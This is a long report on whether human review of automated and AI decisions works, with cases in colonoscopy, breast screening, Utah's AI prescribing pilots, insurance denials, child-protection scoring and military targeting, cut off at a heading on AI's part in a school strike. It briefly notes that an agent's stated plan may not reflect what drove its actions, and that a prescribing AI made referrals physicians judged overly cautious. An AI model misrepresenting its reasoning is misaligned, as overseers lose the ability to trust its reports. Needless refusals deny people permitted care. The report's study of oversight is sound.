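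Two other studies found no lasting decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who started with high detection rates maintained them. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, points out that the team included developers of the software and that no beginners took part.

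Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference well within chance. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, but the gain that remained after its removal disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

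The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still switching between days with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may therefore be temporary. The Norwegian study could still have missed a modest decline, and three of its inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Budzyń and two co-authors describe their own work as "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about the Polish study, published alongside the letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. None of the three studies tests Bainbridge's concern about the next generation, since even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study began.

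### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer may sign off an error that she lacked the time, information or skill to catch. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people hold a human responsible for the behaviour of an automated system she had little control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas a moral crumple zone, according to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of an Air France Airbus in 2009.

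The reviewer with 72 seconds per case is in this position. Her employer set the caseload and the vendor designed the screen, but an investigator will find her name on the approval. Her presence also benefits the organisation even if she catches no errors. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved, and warns that they may trust a diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the approval did not make it more accurate.

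Elish argues from case studies, which show a pattern but not how common it is. A reviewer who had the time, information and authority to stop a wrong decision but did not look still shares responsibility for it. The concept is most useful before an accident, when an organisation can still ask whether the person who will be held responsible for a decision is able to change it.

### Judging the case before seeing the answer

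Researchers have tested most remedies in experiments with prepared cases. The evidence from working clinics mainly concerns regular practice without AI.

The direct remedy for anchoring is to show the reviewer the system's judgement only after she has reached her own. This produces an independent opinion, but she still has to decide which judgement to trust when the two differ. In-Mind describes a hypothetical tool that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, used by doctors who are right 80% of the time. If each diagnosis is a yes-or-no question and the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the doctor's, the two would disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases. The doctor would be right in 80 of these and the tool in 180, so without further evidence she should usually defer to the tool.

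The physicians who tested CORA, the medical question-answering tool, answered each question before seeing its advice, but their final answers still contained more errors than CORA's own. Since none of them saw the advice first, the experiment doesn't show how much answering before seeing it helped.

Reviewers who judge first also lose most of the time the system was supposed to save. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with computer assistance, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

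### Prompts, warnings and explanations

A less demanding approach, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to interrupt the reviewer briefly so that she stops to think, for example by asking her for the evidence behind a diagnosis before she can approve it. In their reply, Budzyń and his co-authors write that behavioural research suggests this might help, but that few studies have examined people's reliance on AI using outcomes that matter to patients. Compulsory steps can also become routine. Plants used to make operators keep a written log so that they would pay attention to the instruments, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

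Warnings have had mixed results. In the trial with planted errors in ChatGPT-5.1's advice, accuracy warnings raised physicians' diagnostic scores by 7.6 points, which suggests that instruction can reduce automation bias more than Parasuraman and Manzey concluded. But in the hiring and lending experiment, warning people that the model could lead to discrimination, without identifying which cases to doubt, did not measurably change how closely they followed it.

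The EDPS recommends giving a confidence score with each output, which can strengthen human review. The score helps only if it tends to be lower when the system is wrong. The EDPS also cautions that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities, and a high score on a wrong answer could make the reviewer less likely to question it.

Explanations often fail for a similar reason. People tend to treat fluency and detail as signs of accuracy, but a wrong answer can also come with a fluent, detailed explanation. The CORA physicians mostly abandoned their own correct answers when they thought a citation supported the tool's wrong one. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, although an agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

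Explanations are more useful when they make checking quicker. The court reviewers who became faster and more accurate with an AI assistant had citations to help them verify the paperwork. Bainbridge thought that an operator could monitor an automatic controller's decisions only if the computer made them by methods and at a speed that a person could follow, even where this was technically less efficient. A system that people can check may therefore have to run more slowly.

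### Training, rotation and practice without AI

Training in the work seems to protect reviewers more than training about AI. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than inexperienced radiologists did. The physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output, but they still did worse when the advice they were offered contained errors. That trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped somewhat. Expertise, however, is expensive and takes years to acquire.

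Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers to protect their attention. The vigilance experiments support this, but they suggest turns of only about half an hour. Rotation suits work made up of separate cases, such as scans or letters, where short turns are easy to arrange if there are enough qualified people. In a continuous process, short turns conflict with situation awareness, because a newcomer could spend much of her turn working out what is going on.

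Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impractical. A simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but learning to react quickly and accurately requires a realistic one, and no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes intermittently returning control to the operator as a well-understood way to prevent complacency. Van de Sande and colleagues propose the same for doctors, with scheduled periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off.

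The colonoscopy studies come closest to testing this remedy in a workplace, and their results conflict. The centre that had AI in only half its rooms maintained its unaided detection rate for three years. The Polish doctors still did 47% of examinations without AI after its introduction, far more unaided practice than a short period per shift would provide, but their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused that fall, practice alone was not enough to prevent it.

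How much patients would lose if AI were switched off depends on their doctor's experience. In Norway, experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so their patients would lose little. Inexperienced doctors found more with AI. They have the most to learn from practising without it, but they would miss more polyps while doing so.

### Sending fewer cases to people

In the earlier example, a reviewer who checked only the 200 most doubtful of 1,000 cases left fewer errors than one who checked them all. Selecting cases makes errors less rare among those she reviews, with one in five wrong instead of one in twenty, and gives her five times as long for each. Deliberately adding errors would also give her more errors to find, but Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it.

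With selective review, nobody checks the other 800 cases, which include 10 errors. These are likely to be the errors the system was most confident about. The reviewer also no longer sees the routine cases that show her what normal looks like, and Bainbridge argued that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder.

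## How is human review used in medicine?

Breast screening programmes, telehealth companies and health insurers combine software with review by clinicians, but they use the clinicians' time differently. In a Swedish screening trial, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan. In Utah, doctors check an AI system's prescriptions less and less as it builds up a record. At some American insurers, doctors sign refusals that software has prepared. The evidence is strongest for breast screening, where researchers have run a randomised trial with more than 100,000 women. Utah's pilots have produced only a few months of data, and most of the evidence about insurers comes from journalists and lawsuits.

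### Breast screening with one radiologist or two

In many screening programmes two radiologists read every mammogram, although radiologists are scarce and most of the images show no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could reserve the second reading for the women most likely to need it. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported screening, which worked as follows:

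1. The clinic took the mammogram in the usual way.
2. The software gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
3. Examinations with low and intermediate scores went to one radiologist, and those with the highest score went to two.
4. The software marked suspicious areas on the image, but radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That averages roughly 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, which fits the 44% cut in reading work described in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

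Radiologists using AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 under standard reading (*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*). *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which the rates were 6.1 and 5.1, a difference that could have been due to chance. In that analysis, 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive, meaning they were recalled but no cancer was found.

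A programme can find more cancers at screening without missing fewer dangerous ones, so the trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (82 cancers) and 1.76 without (93 cancers).

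### How much the Swedish trial proves

ecancer's press summary, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, presents this result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the result narrowly meets that standard but does not establish whether interval cancers fell.

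The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger. Sensitivity, the share of all cancers (including interval cancers) that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference that would seldom arise by chance. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

However, sensitivity also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm. Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and earlier treatment may help those women. Others may never have needed treatment. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that overdiagnosis is unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive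 and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since a small cancer can also be slow-growing. Longer follow-up would help settle the question.

The MASAI trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it cannot show how much the remaining radiologist contributed. It also tested the risk score and the marks on the image together, so it cannot separate their effects. Radiologists in experiments often followed wrong suggestions, and some may have done so here, but the overall false-positive rate did not worsen. For a programme that already uses two readers, the trial is good evidence that software can replace one of them in most cases.

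A different Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, kept both radiologists and hid the AI's results from them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the software acted as an independent third reader and could send a case to a consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it. This arrangement keeps the radiologists from anchoring on the software's answer, but it does not reduce the number of initial readings they do.

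### Why the German study is weaker evidence

PRAIM, the German study reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, was much larger. It covered 463,094 women in the country's ordinary screening programme, where two readers assess each examination. The software labelled examinations that it rated as clearly normal. It also prompted radiologists to look again if they had judged an examination normal that it rated as highly suspicious.

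With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3), and a larger share of those recalled had cancer (17.9%, compared with 14.9%).

PRAIM's weakness is that radiologists chose whether to use AI for each examination, whereas MASAI assigned participants to groups at random. The AI group in PRAIM would have contained more cancers from the start if radiologists used the software more often on worrying images, and fewer if they used it mainly on easy cases. PRAIM adjusted for recorded differences between the groups, but could not adjust for a radiologist's unrecorded first impression. It also reported cancers found at screening but not the interval cancers needed to estimate how many the radiologists missed.

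MASAI provides the better estimate of the software's effect, but PRAIM shows that many radiologists could use such software in routine work without recalling more women. The increase in detection was similar in the two studies.

### Prescriptions with less review at each stage

In MASAI, a radiologist read every image before the woman received a result. Utah, by contrast, allows some AI-generated prescriptions to reach a pharmacy before any doctor has seen them. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates the profession can agree to relax a rule for one company for a limited period, but such an agreement is not an endorsement.

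Nolla Health, a New York company, began a one-year pilot in October 2026 covering first prescriptions for acne. Its app photographs the patient's face, asks about medical history and calculates a severity score. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) describes three stages. Doctors take part in the first 100 prescriptions, review the next 400 after the AI issues them, and then check only a sample.

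The state describes the stages differently. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, two physicians must independently approve every prescription in the first stage. A company can apply to move on only after physicians and the AI agree in at least 95% of "hundreds of cases", with no missed hard stops, which are conditions that must end the automated process. In the second stage, physicians review prescriptions weekly, after they are issued. In the third, monthly audits cover at least 10% of prescriptions. Hundreds of cases would exceed the 100 reported in the press for the first stage, so the press counts may be minimums.

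The pilot also has tight operational limits. Nolla may treat only adults with mild to moderate acne, using creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not prescribe oral drugs, and the system must block or refer patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding. If a severe adverse event occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review.

Utah's earlier programme, run by the company Doctronic since January 2026, only renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It is not allowed to change doses or renew controlled substances. Its drug list is far longer, with 191 medicines when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described it. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), physicians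 review renewals for the first 250 patients before they are issued and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. They then check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

### What error rate could these reviews reveal?

The table's second column gives the highest error rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with reviewers finding no errors, assuming they would recognise any error in the cases they reviewed. The third column gives the chance that the reviewed cases would include at least one error if the AI made a serious mistake in 1 of every 1,000 cases.

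| Cases reviewed | Highest compatible error rate | Chance of meeting a 1-in-1,000 error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, before issue) | 3% | 10% |
| 500 (Nolla, both full-review stages) | 0.6% | 39% |
| 250 (Doctronic, before issue) | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, both full-review stages) | 0.24% | 71% |

Reviewing the first 100 acne prescriptions can therefore reveal that a system is often wrong, but not that it makes rare, dangerous errors. Reviewers also miss errors. If they caught only a third, as the physicians did with the medical question-answering tool CORA, finding no errors in 100 prescriptions would be compatible with an error rate of nearly 9%.

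Review is weaker still when doctors check only a sample of prescriptions. If they check 10%, they have a 90% chance of missing any given error unless a patient or pharmacist reports it. This may be acceptable for acne creams, because the drug list and the exclusions limit how much harm an error can do. It is harder to justify for Doctronic, whose list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban.

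Across 191 medicines, 250 renewals average little more than one each. Utah has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances only after 250 prescriptions in that group. It also removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, from the list.

### The first results from Utah

Nolla's pilot is two months old, so the available results come from Doctronic's. In its first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

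A second physician then reviewed the recommendations that the first had not approved. Agreement rose to 97% when approval by either physician counted. This procedure can only raise the figure, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first physician had approved, including any she approved wrongly. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and judged the information its AI had gathered, so they could easily miss something the AI had failed to ask about. The state has started an independent review.

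The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines in a similar pilot, to reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Agreement of 91% or 97% would not meet either threshold. Doctronic's pilot agreement lists concordance as a benchmark but gives no figure.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated the disagreements between AI and physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at most. At that point a physician still had to approve every renewal, so these results are little evidence of how safe the system would be without that review.

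The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the programme only after the fact, and asked the state to suspend it. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials refused, saying that a licensed physician was reviewing every decision. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but it does not cover the later phases, which were the board's main worry.

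### When does a check count as review?

Utah officials are now drafting a permanent law, and their definition of "meaningful review" would exclude the later stages of their own pilots. A clinician would have to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with authority to change or reject it. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) lists five practices that would not count:

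- spot checks on some of the outputs
- review that comes only once the patient has received the output
- confirmation that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more
- a default under which the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing
- review by someone whose caseload, time or information does not allow a proper judgement

Companies could still use weaker checks, but only under a temporary agreement like Nolla's. The last item on the list is the most unusual because it makes working conditions part of the legal definition. The text is a draft for the 2027 session and may change.

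Under the draft, the law would also presume that a clinician who acts on a wrong output met the standard of care, unless a reasonable provider would have caught the error. Current attitudes among potential jurors seem to push clinicians towards the AI's answer too. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. The share who sided with the patient was 56.3% when the story didn't involve AI and 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed. It dropped to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

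A radiologist who expects such a jury has a reason to accept flags she believes are wrong, which would increase false positives. In a second experiment, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when she had also read it beforehand. Reading the scan before seeing the flag could therefore protect her in court as well as reduce anchoring, though it takes more time.

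### Doctors who sign insurers' refusals

American health insurers use software to compare requests for payment with their coverage rules. When an insurer refuses a treatment as medically unnecessary, a doctor usually has to sign the decision. The doctor is supposed to protect the patient from a wrong refusal, but works for the insurer, which saves money by refusing.

In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna. The software checked whether Cigna accepted the test or procedure in a claim for the patient's diagnosis, and sent mismatches to doctors for denial. Over two months in 2022 the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor cannot read a patient's file in that time, and so could not have found a reason in it to pay the claim.

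Cigna replied that PxDx was simple code-matching and not AI, that it covered routine, low-cost procedures, and that it ran after treatment, so nobody went without care. A wrong refusal after treatment leads to a bill rather than a missed treatment. But if the task needed only code-matching, the doctor's signature only gave the appearance of medical judgement.

In a lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023, families of deceased patients allege that the company used a tool called nH Predict to end payment for nursing care against doctors' advice. The tool estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth says that the tool helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract to proceed.

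UnitedHealth or a judge reversed about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed, so the families put the tool's error rate at 90%. That figure does not measure how often the tool is wrong overall, because by the families' account only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those with strong cases are probably more likely to do so. The reversals do suggest that the company's reviewers missed some wrong refusals. Someone independent would have to re-examine a random sample of all denials to find out how many.

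Legislators have responded by requiring that a clinician make the decision. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The reviewer must consider the patient's own clinical history, and the software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans, also require insurers to base decisions on the patient's individual circumstances and to have a qualified professional review a case before denying it.

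These rules prohibit software from denying coverage on its own, but Cigna's doctors were already signing the denials. The rules are less effective at preventing hurried reviews, since SB 1120 sets no minimum review time and an inspector would need records of what the doctor opened and for how long. Utah's proposed definition addresses this problem more directly by disqualifying a reviewer who has too many cases or too little time, but it covers clinical AI and not insurance decisions.

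### When clinician review keeps software outside FDA regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and it must offer recommendations to a health professional. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

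The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

The test depends on what the software is meant to let clinicians do, so software can pass even if they don't actually check it. A developer can meet the last condition by explaining the software's data, logic and limits, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing, as with CORA's citations.

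Mammography software is a device because it analyses medical images, however carefully a radiologist checks its results. Nolla's app also analyses images, and in its later stages no clinician reviews the prescription before it is issued, so the app does not appear to fit the exemption either. Utah can relax its own licensing rules for the company, but the state acknowledges that its agreements do not change the FDA's authority over medical software.

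## What does human sign-off achieve in government and military decisions?

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring an official to make or approve the final decision. For example, software may give a score or recommendation to a social worker deciding whether to investigate a family, a judge passing sentence, or a commander ordering a strike. How much this requirement protects people depends largely on whether the official has information the software lacks and enough time to use it.

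### Green's two objections

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

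Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. A restriction on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid because, read literally, it no longer applies once a person plays even a nominal part. Discretion gives officials real power, but they may use it badly. American judges regularly depart from risk assessments, often by detaining defendants whom the tool recommended for release, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Police in London instead trusted live facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.

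None of the policies defines "meaningful" oversight, but they suggest that the official should be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. However, Green argues that officials tend to overrule algorithms in the wrong cases, and that neither explanations nor training reliably prevents automation bias.

The second objection is that an ineffective safeguard makes a flawed tool easier to adopt. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence can't improve sentencing.

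Oversight can also shift blame to junior staff. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective, since they had chosen to use the system. This is another example of Elish's moral crumple zone, and here the decision to buy the system escapes scrutiny.

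### Justifying the tool in advance

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it, in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm belongs in the decision at all. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests:

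- If the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone.
- If it needs little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm should make most or all of the decisions. Too much human involvement could make them worse.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the algorithm should have a role only if rigorous research shows that it helps.

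If people will work with the algorithm, the report must also include evidence that they can oversee it. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with practitioners, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and can refuse approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the council's approval.

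Several later papers accept much of this criticism but still support oversight. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* agrees that current policy rests on doubtful assumptions about human judgement but regards oversight as a necessary safeguard. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that some arrangements work better than others, and that failures often have causes outside the person's control, so the law should assign responsibility according to the arrangement. Gaube and colleagues note that Green's first stage is difficult in practice because oversight requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria.

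A more serious reply is that much of Green's evidence compares people using an algorithm with the algorithm alone, and shows them failing to improve on its results or making them worse. An agency whose staff already decide without an algorithm also needs to know whether they would decide better with one. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions, which fits the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Studies of child protection have made both comparisons in real cases.

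### Call screeners who overrode a faulty score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It uses records on welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health to give each report a score from 1 to 20. If the score for the child's risk of being removed from home reaches 18, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker who doesn't want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

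After the launch, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so some of the scores that workers saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used this fault to study how workers respond to errors in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out cases in which the worker had no choice.

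Workers investigated 66% of the reports that the tool labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake, so they overrode 43% of the mistaken labels even though each override needed approval. They responded more strongly when the tool understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated reports with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports in this range. This suggests that the workers had picked out families who needed help.

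De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. Workers also knew what the caller had said, and they had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, so staff hired later might not do as well.

The study is a limited test of oversight. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the "right" score was the tool's own score, calculated correctly. The study shows that people can catch a data fault when they have the correct data in front of them, but it is much weaker evidence that they would notice a bias in the model or a mistake in the records themselves.

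Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county and measured what happened to the children. Teams of about five social workers could see a risk score for some reported families, chosen at random, and were free to ignore it. In a sample of 4,681, hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower in the group whose scores were shown, although the teams did not investigate a larger share of families.

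The teams did not simply investigate the cases with the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool let them pay more attention to information it did not cover, such as changes in a family's circumstances. For legal and practical reasons, no group of cases was left to the tool alone, but Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams using it did better than the tool would have done by itself.

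Together these studies are good evidence against the broadest version of Green's first objection. They are also consistent with his proposal, since he wants agencies to produce evidence like the trial's, although the trial used live cases and he wants testing beforehand.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Officials also took part in the decisions behind the Dutch childcare benefits affair, but this did not prevent mass harm. Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated some 26,000 parents as fraudsters and often made them repay a whole year's benefit or more. Many owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee called this an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

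From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk model to select benefit claims for checking. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a risk factor. An official then reviewed the high-risk claims without knowing why the model had selected them. She could check a family's paperwork, but could not tell from one file that the model was selecting too many foreign parents. Detecting that would have required systemic oversight, with selection rates compared across thousands of claims.

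Careful checking could even make things worse for a family. Under the authority's all-or-nothing rule, parents could lose the entire benefit over a missing document or a small unpaid contribution, so an official who correctly found a minor mistake could set off a ruinous demand for repayment. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, accepted this rule until October 2019.

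Software was only one cause of the affair. The harsh recovery of benefits began before the risk model was introduced, and fraud teams also investigated childcare agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them. The affair is therefore poor evidence about how often officials miss an algorithm's errors. It better supports another of Green's arguments, that even perfect review of individual outputs cannot fix an unjust policy.

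### When checking means redoing the work

An official who receives a risk score still has to combine it with what she knows about the case. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that large language models remove this division of labour. In their example, police forces want to use such models to summarise evidence, sort incoming reports and draft intelligence assessments. The model then does the officer's analysis, and she can find its mistakes only if she already knows the right answer or works it out from the documents. The tool therefore saves her little work unless the result goes without a proper check.

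Suppose an officer needs 50 minutes to read a case file and 10 minutes to summarise it. A model can write the summary in seconds, but she still has to read the file to make sure the summary leaves out nothing important. If she checks it fully, the model saves her at most 10 minutes of the hour. A force that expects to save more is relying on her to skip part of the check.

The argument is strongest for omissions and weaker for statements that an officer can trace to a source, because looking up one cited page is much quicker than reading the file. The court reviewers could do this with their AI assistant's citations. Relins and Birks report no experiment of their own, so how much time proper checking would take in police work is still an open question.

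They also doubt that reserving careful review for "high-stakes" uses would solve the problem, because an incident summary may seem routine until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection. They recommend narrow, purpose-built tools where feasible, and a pause in the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers can evaluate it for particular police tasks.

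### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the American military's main policy on autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires them to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

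The directive does not specify what level is appropriate and does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander may exercise her judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon. "Meaningful human control", a phrase that many campaigners and governments prefer, is no more precise, and Green notes there is no consensus on what it entails.

The department issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revision kept the phrase about human judgement and added a requirement to follow the department's ethical principles for AI. The directive also calls for realistic testing, and for senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. This process resembles Green's first stage but does not include public approval.

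Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in June, in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

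These rules largely do not cover software that only proposes targets, because it does not fire anything. If a person approves each target and a missile flies to the chosen coordinates, a human has formally made the decision. The rules do not ensure that this person had good reason to believe the file identified the target correctly.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other reports give death tolls of up to about 180.

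Two officials told The Intercept that American military investigators had also preliminarily concluded that the United States carried out the attack (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). A person briefed on a preliminary assessment told CBS News that the military had not deliberately targeted the school and may have used old intelligence that still listed the area as part of a military site.

The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its investigation on 26 November, according to Newsweek, so most of what is publicly known about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Lawmakers say a general from outside US Central Command, which is responsible for the region, submitted a first version of the findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. The head of the command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End,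 Centcom Chief Says*).

The best-supported cause is an out-of-date record. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes satellite images showing that the site had gained separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Officials told Bloomberg that military records still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter that relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that an analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main database.

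### What part did AI play?

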